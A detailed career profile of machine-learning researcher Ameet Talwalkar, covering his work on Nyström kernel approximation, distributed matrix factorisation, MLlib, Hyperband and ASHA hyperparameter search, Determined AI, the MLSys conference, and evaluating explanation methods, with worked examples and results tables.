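# Ameet Talwalkar: Career and Research from New York University to Datadog

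## New York and Berkeley: machine learning on very large datasets

Ameet Talwalkar is a machine-learning researcher, an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and chief scientist at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring other software. Machine learning is the study of models, which are programs that developers fit to example data instead of writing the rules by hand. This fitting is called training. When a dataset is too large for one computer, researchers use a cluster, a group of networked computers that share one computation. Talwalkar's early work is mostly about datasets of this size.

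He took his first degree at Yale, probably in 2002. His published biographies omit the year, but Benefunder's *Addressing challenges in statistical machine learning to make data useful*, a profile from his time in Los Angeles, lists a Yale undergraduate prize in computer science for 2002. He began his doctorate at New York University in about 2006 and finished it in May 2010 under Mehryar Mohri. In 2011 he received a US National Science Foundation fellowship for postdoctoral work in the AMPLab, a data-analysis laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) hired him as an assistant professor for 2014–15, according to UCLA Samueli's *New Faculty 2014-15* (2014). O'Reilly's conference biography, *Ameet Talwalkar*, places him at Carnegie Mellon by spring 2018 and lists him as chief scientist of Determined AI, a company he had co-founded.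 He joined Datadog later. He also led the creation of the MLSys conference, according to Datadog's *Ameet Talwalkar*.

### Kernel matrices and the Nyström method

Talwalkar's thesis is about kernel methods, a family of algorithms that work only from similarity scores between pairs of data points. A function called the kernel computes these scores. Kernel methods are appealing in large part because researchers have wide freedom in choosing this function. For example, a kernel for proteins can incorporate knowledge about proteins. The scores for all pairs form the kernel matrix, a table with one row and one column for every data point.

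For $n$ points, that table has $n^2$ entries, and many of the algorithms need on the order of $n^3$ operations to invert or decompose it. In *Matrix Approximation for Large-scale Learning*, Talwalkar (2010) gave the example of a dataset he used with 18 million points. Its table would fill about 1,300 terabytes, which works out to four bytes for each of 324 trillion entries. Even if the table could have been stored, nobody could have run $n^3$ operations on it.

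His remedy was to compute a few columns of the table and estimate the rest. The Nyström method for doing this dates from 1928, when it served numerical integration, and Christopher Williams and Matthias Seeger brought it to kernel algorithms in 2000. Call the full kernel matrix $K$ and pick $l$ of its $n$ columns at random. $C$ is the $n \times l$ table of those columns. $W$ is the small $l \times l$ block where the chosen columns cross the rows of the same points. The approximation is

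$$K \approx C\,W^{+}C^{\top}$$

where $C^{\top}$ is $C$ turned on its side and $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever $W$ has one.

A two-point example shows what comes out right and what does not. Suppose

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the sample is the first column. Then $C$ is the column $(4, 2)$, $W$ is the single number 4, and $W^{+}$ is 1/4. Multiplying out gives

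$$C\,W^{+}C^{\top} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 16 & 8 \\ 8 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the last entry is wrong, at 1 instead of 3. The method did not use that entry and estimated the second point's similarity to itself from each point's similarity to the first. In general, entries in a sampled row or column are exact, and the rest are estimated through the sampled points. Had the last entry of $K$ been 1, the second column would have been half the first, and one sample would have recovered the whole matrix. The thesis includes a general theorem that the approximation is exact when $W$ has the same rank as $K$. The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Kernel matrices from real data rarely have low rank, but many are close to a matrix that does.

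In practice one also trims $W$ to its $k$ most important directions, and the method then takes on the order of $l^3 + kln$ operations. With 18 million points, 10,000 sampled columns and $k = 100$, that is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations, compared with $6 \times 10^{21}$ for the full computation.

Column sampling is an alternative to the Nyström method that starts from the same columns but decomposes $C$ instead of $W$. Both methods approximate the singular value decomposition of $K$, which breaks a matrix into directions (singular vectors) and the weight of each (singular values). Talwalkar compared them on five datasets of faces, handwritten digits, proteins and abalones, all with fewer than ten thousand points so that he could check the results against the exact answer. Column sampling produced better singular values, and on every dataset it produced better versions of all the top 100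 singular vectors. It was also more accurate at matrix projection, which rebuilds $K$ by projecting the full matrix onto the directions found. Nyström was more accurate at spectral reconstruction, which rebuilds $K$ from the approximate directions and weights alone. On a sixth matrix, which was sparse and had slowly decreasing singular values, the two methods performed about equally well.

Nyström is the better choice here because matrix projection needs every entry of $K$, and the full matrix is unavailable at 18 million points. The thesis abstract describes Nyström as superior "in the context of large-scale learning", and that claim depends on the qualification.

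In the same years, Talwalkar also worked on a method that runs several small Nyström approximations on different samples and takes their weighted average. It suits a cluster because each machine can compute one approximation. The New York Academy of Sciences gave him a best student paper award for this work, according to NYU's *Graduate student Ameet Talwalkar receives NYAS Best Student Paper Award*.

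### The study of 18.2 million faces

The large dataset was a collection of face images from the web, each 48 by 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers. When a head turns, most of those numbers change, though only the angle of the head varies. Manifold learning tries to recover the few factors that vary, such as that angle. The largest earlier study of this kind had used 267,000 items of music data.

Talwalkar used an algorithm called Isomap, which links each image to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two faraway images by the shortest chain of links between them. It then places the images in a space with far fewer dimensions, here 100, so that straight-line distances match the chain lengths as closely as possible. Finding five approximate neighbours for every image took about two days on a cluster of several hundred machines. The full algorithm would next need a chain between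 every pair of images, but Nyström needs only the sampled columns, so he computed chains from 10,000 randomly chosen landmark images to the rest, which took an hour. The final placement took an hour and a half with Nyström and six hours with column sampling.

The web images had no labels, so he measured quality on a smaller Carnegie Mellon set of 35,247 face images, showing 68 people in 13 poses. He reduced the images to 100 dimensions, grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm, and compared the clusters with the poses. Purity measures how often faces in the same cluster share a pose, and accuracy measures how often faces with the same pose are in the same cluster. Exact Isomap was feasible only on a subset of 10,000 images. In the table, principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear method, and Laplacian Eigenmaps is an alternative to Isomap that preserves only local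 neighbourhoods.

| Method | Purity, 10,000 faces | Accuracy, 10,000 faces | Purity, full set | Accuracy, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 54.3% | 46.1% | 54.6% | 46.8% |
| Exact Isomap | 58.4% | 53.3% | – | – |
| Isomap with Nyström | 59.1% | 53.3% | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| Isomap with column sampling | 56.5% | 49.4% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Laplacian Eigenmaps | 35.8% | 69.2% | 39.3% | 74.7% |

On the subset, Nyström with 1,000 sampled columns did as well as the exact computation; the small difference in its favour is statistical noise. Column sampling scored a few points lower, which surprised Talwalkar because the two methods had preserved distances about equally well in his earlier tests. He attributed the gap to the Isomap similarity table, which can have negative eigenvalues on finite data. Column sampling loses the eigenvalues' signs, so the negative ones can't be identified and discarded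 as they can with Nyström. The high accuracy of Laplacian Eigenmaps is an artefact of grouping most faces into a few big clusters, since a single cluster containing every face would score 100%.

So the approximation reduced quality very little, at least where anyone could check. Isomap itself was only moderately good at the task, since many clusters still mixed poses at 60% purity. The evidence for the 18.2 million web faces is visual. Similar poses ended up near each other, and the chains between pictures of celebrities showed smooth transitions. Talwalkar suspected that even 18 million faces were too few to learn the structure exactly. He wrote that Google was by then using the techniques in its social networking application. New York University gave the thesis its computer science dissertation prize in 2011.

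Talwalkar's years in New York also led to a graduate textbook, *Foundations of Machine Learning*, which he wrote with Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh, his officemate during the doctorate. MIT Press published it in 2012. A second edition followed in December 2018, according to the catalogue entry in FreeTechBooks' *Ameet Talwalkar*.

### Divide-Factor-Combine

At Berkeley in 2011, Talwalkar applied the sampling idea to a different kind of table, such as a film service's ratings, with a row for each film and a column for each customer. Nearly all of the table is blank, and the service wants to predict the missing ratings. One approach assumes that the ratings come from an underlying low-rank table and tries to recover it. The good algorithms for this repeated a computationally demanding decomposition of the whole table, one step after another, so adding machines helped little.

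In *Divide-and-Conquer Matrix Factorization*, Jordan, Mackey and Talwalkar proposed Divide-Factor-Combine, a wrapper for matrix factorisation algorithms. It splits a matrix's columns at random into blocks, which separate machines complete in parallel using any existing algorithm. It then combines the completed blocks into one low-rank matrix. One version projects all the blocks onto the directions found in the first block. A stronger version does this for each block in turn and averages the results. Another version, which follows directly from Talwalkar's thesis, completes one random set of columns and one random set of rows and joins them with a generalised Nyström formula.

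On the Netflix Prize data, with over 100 million ratings of 18,000 films by 480,000 customers, the base algorithm took 2,653 seconds. The averaging version, with a tenth of the columns in each block, took 290 seconds and reached the same error, 0.8433. Leaving out the combining step saved only half a second and raised the error to 0.8492. The Nyström version did worst, with an error of 0.9224 at the same sampling rate. Jordan and colleagues attributed this partly to the table having many more columns than rows. This shape makes a slice of columns easier to complete than a slice of rows, and the Nyström version depends on both. They also proved that, with enough columns in each block, the projection version's error is very likely to stay within slightly more than twice the base algorithm's error bound.

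### MLbase and MLlib

Divide-Factor-Combine let one class of algorithms run on many machines. MLbase, a joint project of the AMPLab and Brown University, aimed to do the same for machine learning in general and to make it usable by non-experts. Early in 2013, Gradient Flow's *MLbase* named Tim Kraska and Talwalkar as the project's leaders and described four planned parts: a language, a library of algorithms, an optimiser and a system to run the work. The user would write little more than "do_classify(y, X)", and the optimiser would choose the algorithm.

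By late 2014 the plan had settled into layers, which Talwalkar described in *MLbase*, a set of slides. At the bottom was MLlib, the library of algorithms. Above it was MLI, a programming interface for people writing new algorithms, and above that was MLOpt, which searched for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. On 30 gigabytes of images, an early MLOpt cut a search from five hours to 15 minutes, partly by abandoning models that looked bad early on.

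All of this was built on Spark, a system for running computations on clusters that the same laboratory had released in 2010. The usual tool until then was MapReduce, which writes its results to disk at the end of each job. That works for a single pass over the data, but training reads the same data repeatedly, and with MapReduce every pass has to go through the disk again. One MLbase test made thousands of passes over 1.5 terabytes. *Resilient Distributed Datasets* (Zaharia, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2012) describes how Spark was designed to keep the data in the cluster's memory between passes and still recover when a machine fails.

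The MLI paper shows what a pass consists of. Take logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no label $y$ (1 or 0) from features $x$ by means of weights $w$. Its output is the probability $\sigma(w^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. After looking at one example, training adjusts the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\sigma(w^{\top}x) - y)\,x$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Sparks, Talwalkar and colleagues (2013), in *MLI*, split the data across the machines and had each machine make these adjustments on its own share. One master machine then averaged the resulting weights and broadcast the average, and the next round began from there.

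Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 0, with $\eta = 1$ and two machines holding one example each. The first machine's example has $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. Its prediction is 0.5, so it moves the weight to $0 - (0.5 - 1) \times 2 = 1$. The second machine's example has $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so it moves its copy to $0 - (0.5 - 0) \times 1 = -0.5$. The master averages these to 0.25 and sends the result back to both machines. Only the weights cross the network, while each machine keeps its data in memory.

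Sparks and colleagues tested this on up to 32 machines and about 200 gigabytes of image data. MATLAB, which many researchers used for prototypes, ran out of memory on the largest set, which MLI finished in under ten minutes. Vowpal Wabbit, a specialised program for this kind of model, was on average 35% faster than MLI when the data grew along with the cluster. With a fixed amount of data and 16 or 32 machines, MLI was faster. These times exclude preparing the data for Vowpal Wabbit, which took so long that the team gave up on running it on the full image collection.

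Vowpal Wabbit had one clear design advantage, because its machines combined their weights along a tree and no single master had to receive everything. MLlib later adopted tree-shaped aggregation for the same reason, as *MLlib* (Meng, Bradley and colleagues, 2016), the main account of the library, explains. Development of MLlib began in 2012 as part of MLbase, and the first version, by 11 contributors at Berkeley, came out with Spark 0.8 in September 2013. Less than two years later, the library had over 140 contributors from more than 50 organisations.

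Meng and colleagues compared the speed of MLlib with that of Mahout, an older library that ran on MapReduce. The task was again to predict ratings, using enlarged copies of a set of Amazon reviews on a cluster of 16 machines. Mahout slowed down badly on datasets of moderate size, while MLlib could handle much larger ones. The team attributed Mahout's slowdown to MapReduce's scheduling overhead and poor support for repeated passes over the data, so the result reflects Spark at least as much as the algorithms in MLlib. MLlib also became about three times faster on average between versions 1.0 and 1.1. The largest dataset in Talwalkar's slides had 3.5 billion ratings from 660 million users, and MLlib processed it in 40 minutes on 50 machines.

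Those figures are more than ten years old. The library is still part of Spark, and its recent changes mostly concern how users connect to it. Spark's developers made it usable in version 4.0.0 through Spark Connect, which lets a small program on one computer direct a remote cluster (Apache Spark, *Spark Release 4.0.0*). They declared this route ready for general use from Python in version 4.1.0, released on 11 December 2025 (Apache, 2025). More than 250 people contributed to the 2026 release, version 4.2.0, though that count covers all of Spark (Apache Spark, *Spark Release 4.2.0*).

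Biographies of Talwalkar differ on his role in MLlib. He "started" the project according to MLconf, led its initial development according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ameet Talwalkar*, and helped create it according to Datadog. The project's own records support Datadog's description and partly support Carnegie Mellon's, but they do not establish that he alone started it. He was one of two named leaders of MLbase, from which MLlib came. He and Evan Sparks presented the library in a talk that Durusau (2013), in *Distributed Machine Learning with Spark using MLbase*, noted a month before the release. He is the last of 16 authors on the 2016 paper and one of its two corresponding authors. But the paper does not single out a founder or leader among the 11 original contributors, and Talwalkar's own slides attribute the first release to the "MLbase team in AMPLab".

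When the paper appeared, he had been at UCLA for more than a year, working on statistical machine learning and its uses in genomics. He stayed involved with Spark as a technical adviser to Databricks, which Spark's creators had founded and which employed several of his co-authors. In 2015 he also created an open online course on edX, *Scalable Machine Learning*, based on the algorithms behind MLlib. He was still teaching a version of it in 2018, retitled *Distributed Machine Learning with Apache Spark*.

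## Determined AI and the MLSys conference

MLlib made it possible to train a model across a whole cluster, but the user still had to choose the hyperparameters, such as the size of each learning step and, in a neural network, the number of layers. No formula gives the best set of hyperparameters, or configuration, for a new dataset, so people train models with many configurations and compare their errors on validation data held back from training. When a single model takes days or weeks to train, trying hundreds takes a great deal of computing time. Talwalkar spent the next few years working out how much time a search could save by stopping weak configurations early, as MLOpt had done. In 2017 he co-founded Determined AI, which sold the result as part of a larger system for training models.

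### Successive halving and Hyperband

In the mid-2010s, most research on hyperparameter tuning was about which configuration to try next. The leading approach, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick promising configurations. In 2015 Talwalkar and Kevin Jamieson instead picked configurations at random and stopped training the weaker ones early. They used successive halving, an algorithm that Karnin and colleagues had proposed in 2013 for a different setting. It trains every configuration briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left.

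The cut need not be a half. Suppose a search starts with 27 configurations and keeps the best third each time:

| Round | Configurations | Total training each has had | New training in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 unit | 27 units |
| 2 | 9 | 3 units | 18 units |
| 3 | 3 | 9 units | 18 units |
| 4 | 1 | 27 units | 18 units |

In the second round, nine configurations go from 1 unit of training to 3, which takes 9 × 2 = 18 units. The whole search takes 81 units if the computer saves each model's state and resumes from there, or 108 if every round starts from scratch. Training all 27 configurations fully would take 27 × 27 = 729 units.

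The method goes wrong when early results are a poor guide to final ones. A configuration with small learning steps may improve slowly and still end up the best. If it ranks tenth after one unit of training, the search discards it for good. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, worked out when a cut is safe. Say that two configurations will finish with errors $\nu_1 < \nu_2$, and that after $k$ units of training every configuration's error is within $\gamma(k)$ of its final value. The two are certain to be in the right order once

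$$\gamma(k) < \frac{\nu_2 - \nu_1}{2}$$

If the final errors are 10% and 14%, for example, the cut is safe once every error is within 2 percentage points of its final value. Closer final errors take more training to tell apart, but confusing them does less harm.

In practice nobody knows $\gamma$ beforehand. A fixed budget can therefore go to many configurations with little training each or to a few with a lot, and it is unclear which is better. Hyperband, which Talwalkar developed with Lisha Li, Jamieson, Giulia DeSalvo and Afshin Rostamizadeh, tries several of these trade-offs in turn. Each one is a separate run of successive halving, known as a bracket, and all the brackets have roughly the same budget. With a maximum of 27 units per configuration, their formula gives four brackets:

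| Starting configurations | Training before the first cut | Cost, resuming from saved states |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 unit | 81 units |
| 12 | 3 units | 78 units |
| 6 | 9 units | 90 units |
| 4 | 27 units (no cut) | 108 units |

Every bracket draws new configurations, so Hyperband does not return to the slow-starting configuration that the first bracket discarded. It limits the loss by running the last bracket as ordinary random search with full training, which does not rely on early results. This bracket gets 108 of the 357 units, so even if early results were worthless, Hyperband would be a little over three times slower than random search. If early results are reliable, Hyperband uses about four times as much computation as the best bracket alone, but the user does not have to know which bracket is best.

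The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, with 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Lisha Li and colleagues tuned eight hyperparameters of an image-recognition network. They compared Hyperband with random search and several versions of Bayesian optimisation, gave each method enough computation to train 50 configurations fully, and repeated the comparison ten times. Hyperband was more than ten times faster than the other methods. The first configuration it returned, after a tenth of the budget, often performed about as well as the ones the other methods had found by the end.

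The team then retrained the best network on the training and validation images together, and it got 17.0% of the test images wrong. The best published result from a human expert with the same type of network was an 18% error. One Bayesian method had a published error of 15.0%, but the team could not reproduce it, even with hyperparameters from the method's developers.

Hyperband achieved its largest speed-up with a kernel classifier, the type of model in Talwalkar's thesis, where it was 70 times faster than random search. Training was measured in data points, and training time grew with the square of their number, so testing a configuration on a small sample took little time. Hyperband evaluated over 250 configurations in about 20 minutes, while the other methods evaluated three.

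Other results were less favourable to Hyperband. On photographs of house numbers, a Bayesian method with its own early-stopping rule beat it. Across 117 mostly small datasets, random search with a doubled budget beat every other method, and nearly all the methods' errors were within half a percentage point of random search. Many of those models trained in seconds, so there was little training time to save. Repeating the most aggressive bracket worked better than Hyperband in all but two of the experiments. The less aggressive brackets were mostly unnecessary on these tasks, as the team acknowledged, but they could not have known that in advance.

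### ASHA and slow machines

Successive halving is awkward to run on a cluster. If 27 machines each train one configuration, nobody knows which nine configurations are best until the last machine finishes. If one machine takes an hour and the others take ten minutes, 26 machines do nothing for 50 minutes. A crash on any machine also holds up the whole round.

*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) described the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, or ASHA, which removes the wait. Liam Li was the first author this time, and Talwalkar was again the last. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA checks the results so far at each level of training, starting with the highest. If a configuration is in the best third of those that have finished a level and has not yet moved up, the machine trains it further. If no level has such a configuration,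 the machine starts a new one at the bottom.

So once three configurations have finished their first unit, the best of them moves up immediately. Some of these promotions are mistakes. If the promoted configuration ranks only fourth once nine have finished, a search that waited for all nine would have dropped it. But the number of mistakes at the first level grows roughly as the square root of the number of configurations, so 900 configurations would lead to about 30 mistakes among 300 promotions.

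Liam Li and colleagues tested ASHA with 25 machines on CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes, giving each method 150 minutes and five attempts. Full training took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes, so a method that waited for every machine would waste a lot of time. ASHA reached a test error below 23% in under 25 minutes, compared with about 700 minutes on a single machine. It did much better than the synchronous version and better than BOHB, which chooses configurations by Bayesian optimisation but waits at each cut. It performed about as well as population-based training, an evolutionary method.

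On a second task, where every network had the same architecture, ASHA was only 1.5 times as fast as the two methods that waited, and BOHB's final configuration was slightly better than ASHA's. ASHA's advantage thus depends heavily on how much training times vary.

The largest test used 500 machines to tune language models. ASHA found a good configuration in about the time needed to train one model fully. It was also about three times faster than Vizier, Google's internal tuning service, at reaching a perplexity below 80. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) But the team ran Vizier without early stopping because Google's engineers had told them that feature had a bug. The paper elsewhere puts the usual gain from Vizier's early stopping at about threefold, so a working version might have closed the gap. The comparison with the synchronous version is better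 evidence, and later work agrees with it. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), citing a 2020 study by Klein and colleagues, reports that ASHA often does significantly better than synchronous halving or Hyperband.

### The company

Talwalkar founded Determined AI in San Francisco with Neil Conway and Evan Sparks, according to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's later announcement on Business Wire. Sparks had worked with Talwalkar on MLI and MLlib. Determined AI's web page *We Make Machine Learning Engineers Dramatically More Productive* lists Sparks as chief executive, Conway as chief technology officer and Talwalkar as chief scientist.

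The company raised $2.6 million in 2017, according to Global Venturing's *GV supports Determined AI in $11m round*. It operated quietly until 13 March 2019, when it announced another $11 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Determined AI launches with $11M funding to simplify deep learning projects* (2019). GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led that round. VentureBeat's *GV leads $11 million round in Determined AI deep learning developer platform* reports that Determined AI had 16 employees at the time.

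Determined AI's customers trained neural networks with free tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which define and run a model but leave much of the surrounding work to the user, such as sharing out machines, tracking which data each experiment used, and restarting failed jobs. Large technology companies had built their own systems for this. Talwalkar said in *Determined AI makes its machine* (2020), a news story about the company, that for everyone else "it's really the wild west". Determined AI's platform handled these tasks and hyperparameter search.

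The ASHA paper describes how the platform's scheduler divided graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the training, among users. If one person was running eight configurations that could each use four GPUs, the job got all 32 in the cluster. If a colleague then submitted another large job, each job got 16. The scheduler also limited how many GPUs worked on one model, since each extra GPU adds less speed than the one before. The team calculated that one large image-recognition network could use at most 16 GPUs at 75% efficiency.

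Users had to enter only the number of configurations and the maximum training for each to start a search. By default, the software ran the three most aggressive of five brackets and put about 70% of the configurations in the most aggressive one, where it first dropped weak configurations after 1/256 of full training. Even in the most cautious of the three, the first cut came after 1/16 of full training. Determined AI's default fits the experiments, in which aggressive stopping had usually performed best, but it gives up much of Hyperband's protection for configurations that improve slowly at first.

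In April 2020 the company released the platform's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it. eeNews Europe's *AI infrastructure for everyone goes open source* quotes the company's explanation that training at scale was still too hard for organisations moving from research to production. The platform's users worked in drug development, self-driving vehicles, defence contracting and manufacturing, according to HPE's *Determined AI*.

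Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes servers and supercomputers, bought Determined AI in June 2021. Converge Digest's *HPE acquires Determined AI* (2021) notes that HPE did not disclose the price. In *Determined AI is Joining Hewlett Packard Enterprise*, Conway, Sparks and Talwalkar (2021) argued that AI was turning into a supercomputing problem. They wrote that a laptop had been enough for cutting-edge computer vision research ten years earlier, but that it now took a "massive farm of GPUs". They also told users that HPE was committed to investing in the open-source project and growing it rapidly.

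Talwalkar was chief scientist until the sale, according to his biography at Amplify Partners. This venture capital firm had invested in Determined AI, and he has also been a venture partner at the firm.

In April 2022 HPE began selling Determined AI's software together with servers and networking equipment, as it announced in *Hewlett Packard Enterprise accelerates AI journey from POC to production* (2022). It also sold the software separately as the HPE Machine Learning Development Environment. In 2023 HPE bought Pachyderm, which made software for tracking versions of data. Determined AI merged the two groups of open-source users and repeated that HPE remained committed to open source.

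Public development of the code has since apparently stopped. The last release with new features came out in November 2024. The last release of any kind, version 0.38.1, came out on 19 March 2025, and Determined AI's *Release Notes* (2025) list only security fixes for it. The code repository's last recorded change was a day later, according to Ecosyste.ms. In May 2026, 0.38.1 was still the newest package Determined AI offered for download.

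HPE has stopped selling the hosted version and now labels its documentation "retired". The product sheet for the version that customers install themselves still lists subscriptions. HPE updated that sheet in February 2026, but only to change the visual design. It still advertises custom search algorithms, which the developers removed in November 2024.

Judging by the release notes, hyperparameter search also seems to have been less central to the product than its origins imply. In August 2024 the developers redesigned the main screen because feedback showed that most users ran experiments with a single configuration. The platform was useful to them for running and tracking their training jobs.

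### A conference between two fields

Building the platform took knowledge of both machine learning and computer systems, which covers hardware, operating systems, databases and networks. Researchers in the two fields mostly published at separate conferences. The Conference on Machine Learning and Systems (MLSys) covers both, and Liam Li and colleagues presented ASHA there in 2020. Talwalkar had helped start the conference, then called SysML, in 2018.

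The white paper *MLSys* (Ratner, Alistarh and colleagues, 2019) set out the reasons for the conference. It had more than 60 authors, including Talwalkar as corresponding author. They wrote that running an advanced model on a ready-made dataset had never been easier, but that using one in a real application was increasingly difficult. One problem was cost. The original default method of training an image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had taken 13 days and $2,300 of computing. Labelling the data for a large project could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Other problems were privacy, security and making the tools usable by people without a doctorate in the subject.

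The white paper argues that better learning algorithms alone would not solve these problems, which also depend on the hardware and software around the model. A chip designer, for example, needs to know how much numerical precision a learning algorithm can do without. The large conferences in both fields already had workshops on such questions. The founders wanted a full conference with selective reviewing, and they divided the programme committee, which chooses the papers, evenly between the two fields. Experts from both fields would review all the papers together.

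The white paper is also Talwalkar's public case for specialised conferences. It says MLSys should concentrate on work between the fields, "as opposed to the broad ML or broad Systems space", because a research community with both perspectives would best answer questions in that area. The white paper has no data on how such papers had fared at existing conferences, so the case rests on its authors' judgement.

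Eight people formed the first organising committee in 2018. Talwalkar led it as programme chair, with Dimitris Papailiopoulos of the University of Wisconsin–Madison as co-chair. The others were Peter Bailis, Sarah Bird, Chris Ré, Ben Recht, Virginia Smith and Matei Zaharia, who had led the research behind Spark. Talwalkar was general chair in 2019 and then president of the board, according to Amplify Partners. MLSys still listed him as president in 2023.

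Tianqi Chen is now president. MLSys already listed Chen as president for the 2025 conference, with Talwalkar as an ordinary board member. For 2027, MLSys lists Talwalkar on the steering committee, which gives strategic advice, and no longer on the board. Several current leaders were on the 2018 programme committee, including the board's secretary, Phillip Gibbons, its treasurer, Christopher De Sa, and the 2027 general chair, Joseph Gonzalez.

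MLSys has taken place every year and will hold its tenth conference in Bellevue, Washington, in June 2027. Its steering and programme committees, a rough measure of its growth, had 43 members between them in 2018 and now have more than 110. It has also added a track for papers from industry.

The conference's topics have changed too. Ratner and colleagues did not mention large language models in 2019, but training and running them was a main topic in 2026, according to PyTorch's *MLSys 2026*. The call for 2027 adds systems of AI agents and using language models to design hardware.

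## Carnegie Mellon: testing explanations and coding assistants in use

Talwalkar was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2018, according to O'Reilly, and an associate professor in its Machine Learning Department by August 2024. His group's work ranges from federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many people's devices, to the 2021 "edge of stability" study, which found that neural-network training tends to run right at the limit of stability. In an opinion piece for IEEE Spectrum magazine, quoted in his Carnegie Mellon profile, he predicted that AI's environmental impact would be a defining issue for the field this decade.

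From 2021, Talwalkar worked with Valerie Chen, a doctoral student in the department, on whether the output of machine-learning methods is useful to people. They began with explanation methods, which report why a model gave an output.

### Technical objectives and use cases

A neural network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it rejected a particular loan application. Some explanation methods score each input by its importance to the decision. Others find the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, imitate the model with a simpler one, or identify the training examples that most influenced the decision.

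Researchers usually judge such a method by a technical objective, such as how closely the simpler model imitates the original. Users want the explanation for a specific task, or use case. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers seldom test the link between the two. Papers on new methods tended to promise help with "debugging" or "trust", which are too broad to test. The diagnostics in the paper's subtitle, *Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, are like a doctor's tests. An X-ray can find a broken bone and a heart monitor can find an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health.

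The argument depends on the difference between faithful explanations, which correctly describe what a model does, and useful ones, which help someone with a task. Researchers often measure faithfulness, because they can do it automatically, and then claim usefulness. But a faithful explanation may leave out what the user needs, or the user may misread it.

Chen and colleagues proposed a three-step procedure and illustrated it with a made-up case in which a data scientist suspects that a model finds tennis rackets in photographs by looking for tennis players. The first step is to narrow "debugging" down to this one fault, a reliance on objects that often appear together. The second is to check that simpler tools are not enough, then choose candidate methods. (In a 2020 study by Bansal and colleagues, showing people the model's confidence worked about as well as showing them dedicated explanations.)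 The third is to test the candidates on models known to have the fault and models known to be free of it, first with a simulation and then with people.

They also warned against using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. SHAP, a popular method, divides the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the inputs. Users may take an input's positive score to mean that increasing the input would increase the output, but SHAP does not guarantee this. The 2021 paper did not test how much such mistakes matter, but experiments a year later did.

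### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few explanation methods, often chosen because they are well known. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues screened methods before studies with people, using a trained model as a simulated user.

One of their use cases was about furniture prices. A model predicts an item's price from its height and length, and the user has to say whether the predicted price would rise if the item were longer. The researchers find the right answer by running the pricing model again with a greater length. Each example contains what a person would see, which is the two measurements, the predicted price and an importance score for each measurement. The researchers train the simulated user on many such examples with the right answers, then test it on new ones. The pricing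 model changes from example to example, so the simulated user cannot just memorise how one model behaves. They repeat the process with scores from other methods and with no scores. If accuracy is higher with an explanation than without one, the explanation contains information that helps with the task.

The other two use cases were predicting a model's output and detecting a fault in its training data. To create the fault, the team replaced the ages of some high earners in census records with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. A model trained on these records learns to associate being 38 with a high income.

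Besides SHAP, they tested three methods. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near one data point. Anchors looks for a rule that is enough to determine the output. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a user can read each one directly. The table gives average accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for people in the second and third use cases.

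| Use case | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Would the price rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Is there a data fault? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
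| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

LIME was by far the best method for the price question but much worse than SHAP and GAM at revealing the data fault, so the best method depends on the task.

A small example shows why SHAP fails on prices. Suppose length is the only measurement, the predicted price is $100 - (\text{length} - 5)^2$, and the average price is 80. An item of length 6 has a price of 99. SHAP gives length a score of +19, which correctly measures how far the price is above average, but not how the price would change if the item were longer. At length 7, the price drops to 96. LIME fits a straight line to the prices around length 6. That line falls by 2 for each unit of length, so LIME's score is negative, correctly indicating that a longer item would have a lower price.

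The simulated user also did better with more information. Using SHAP scores, it detected the data fault 63% of the time with one census record per example and was right 99.8% of the time with 100. The team therefore showed people plots that combined the scores from 1,000 records.

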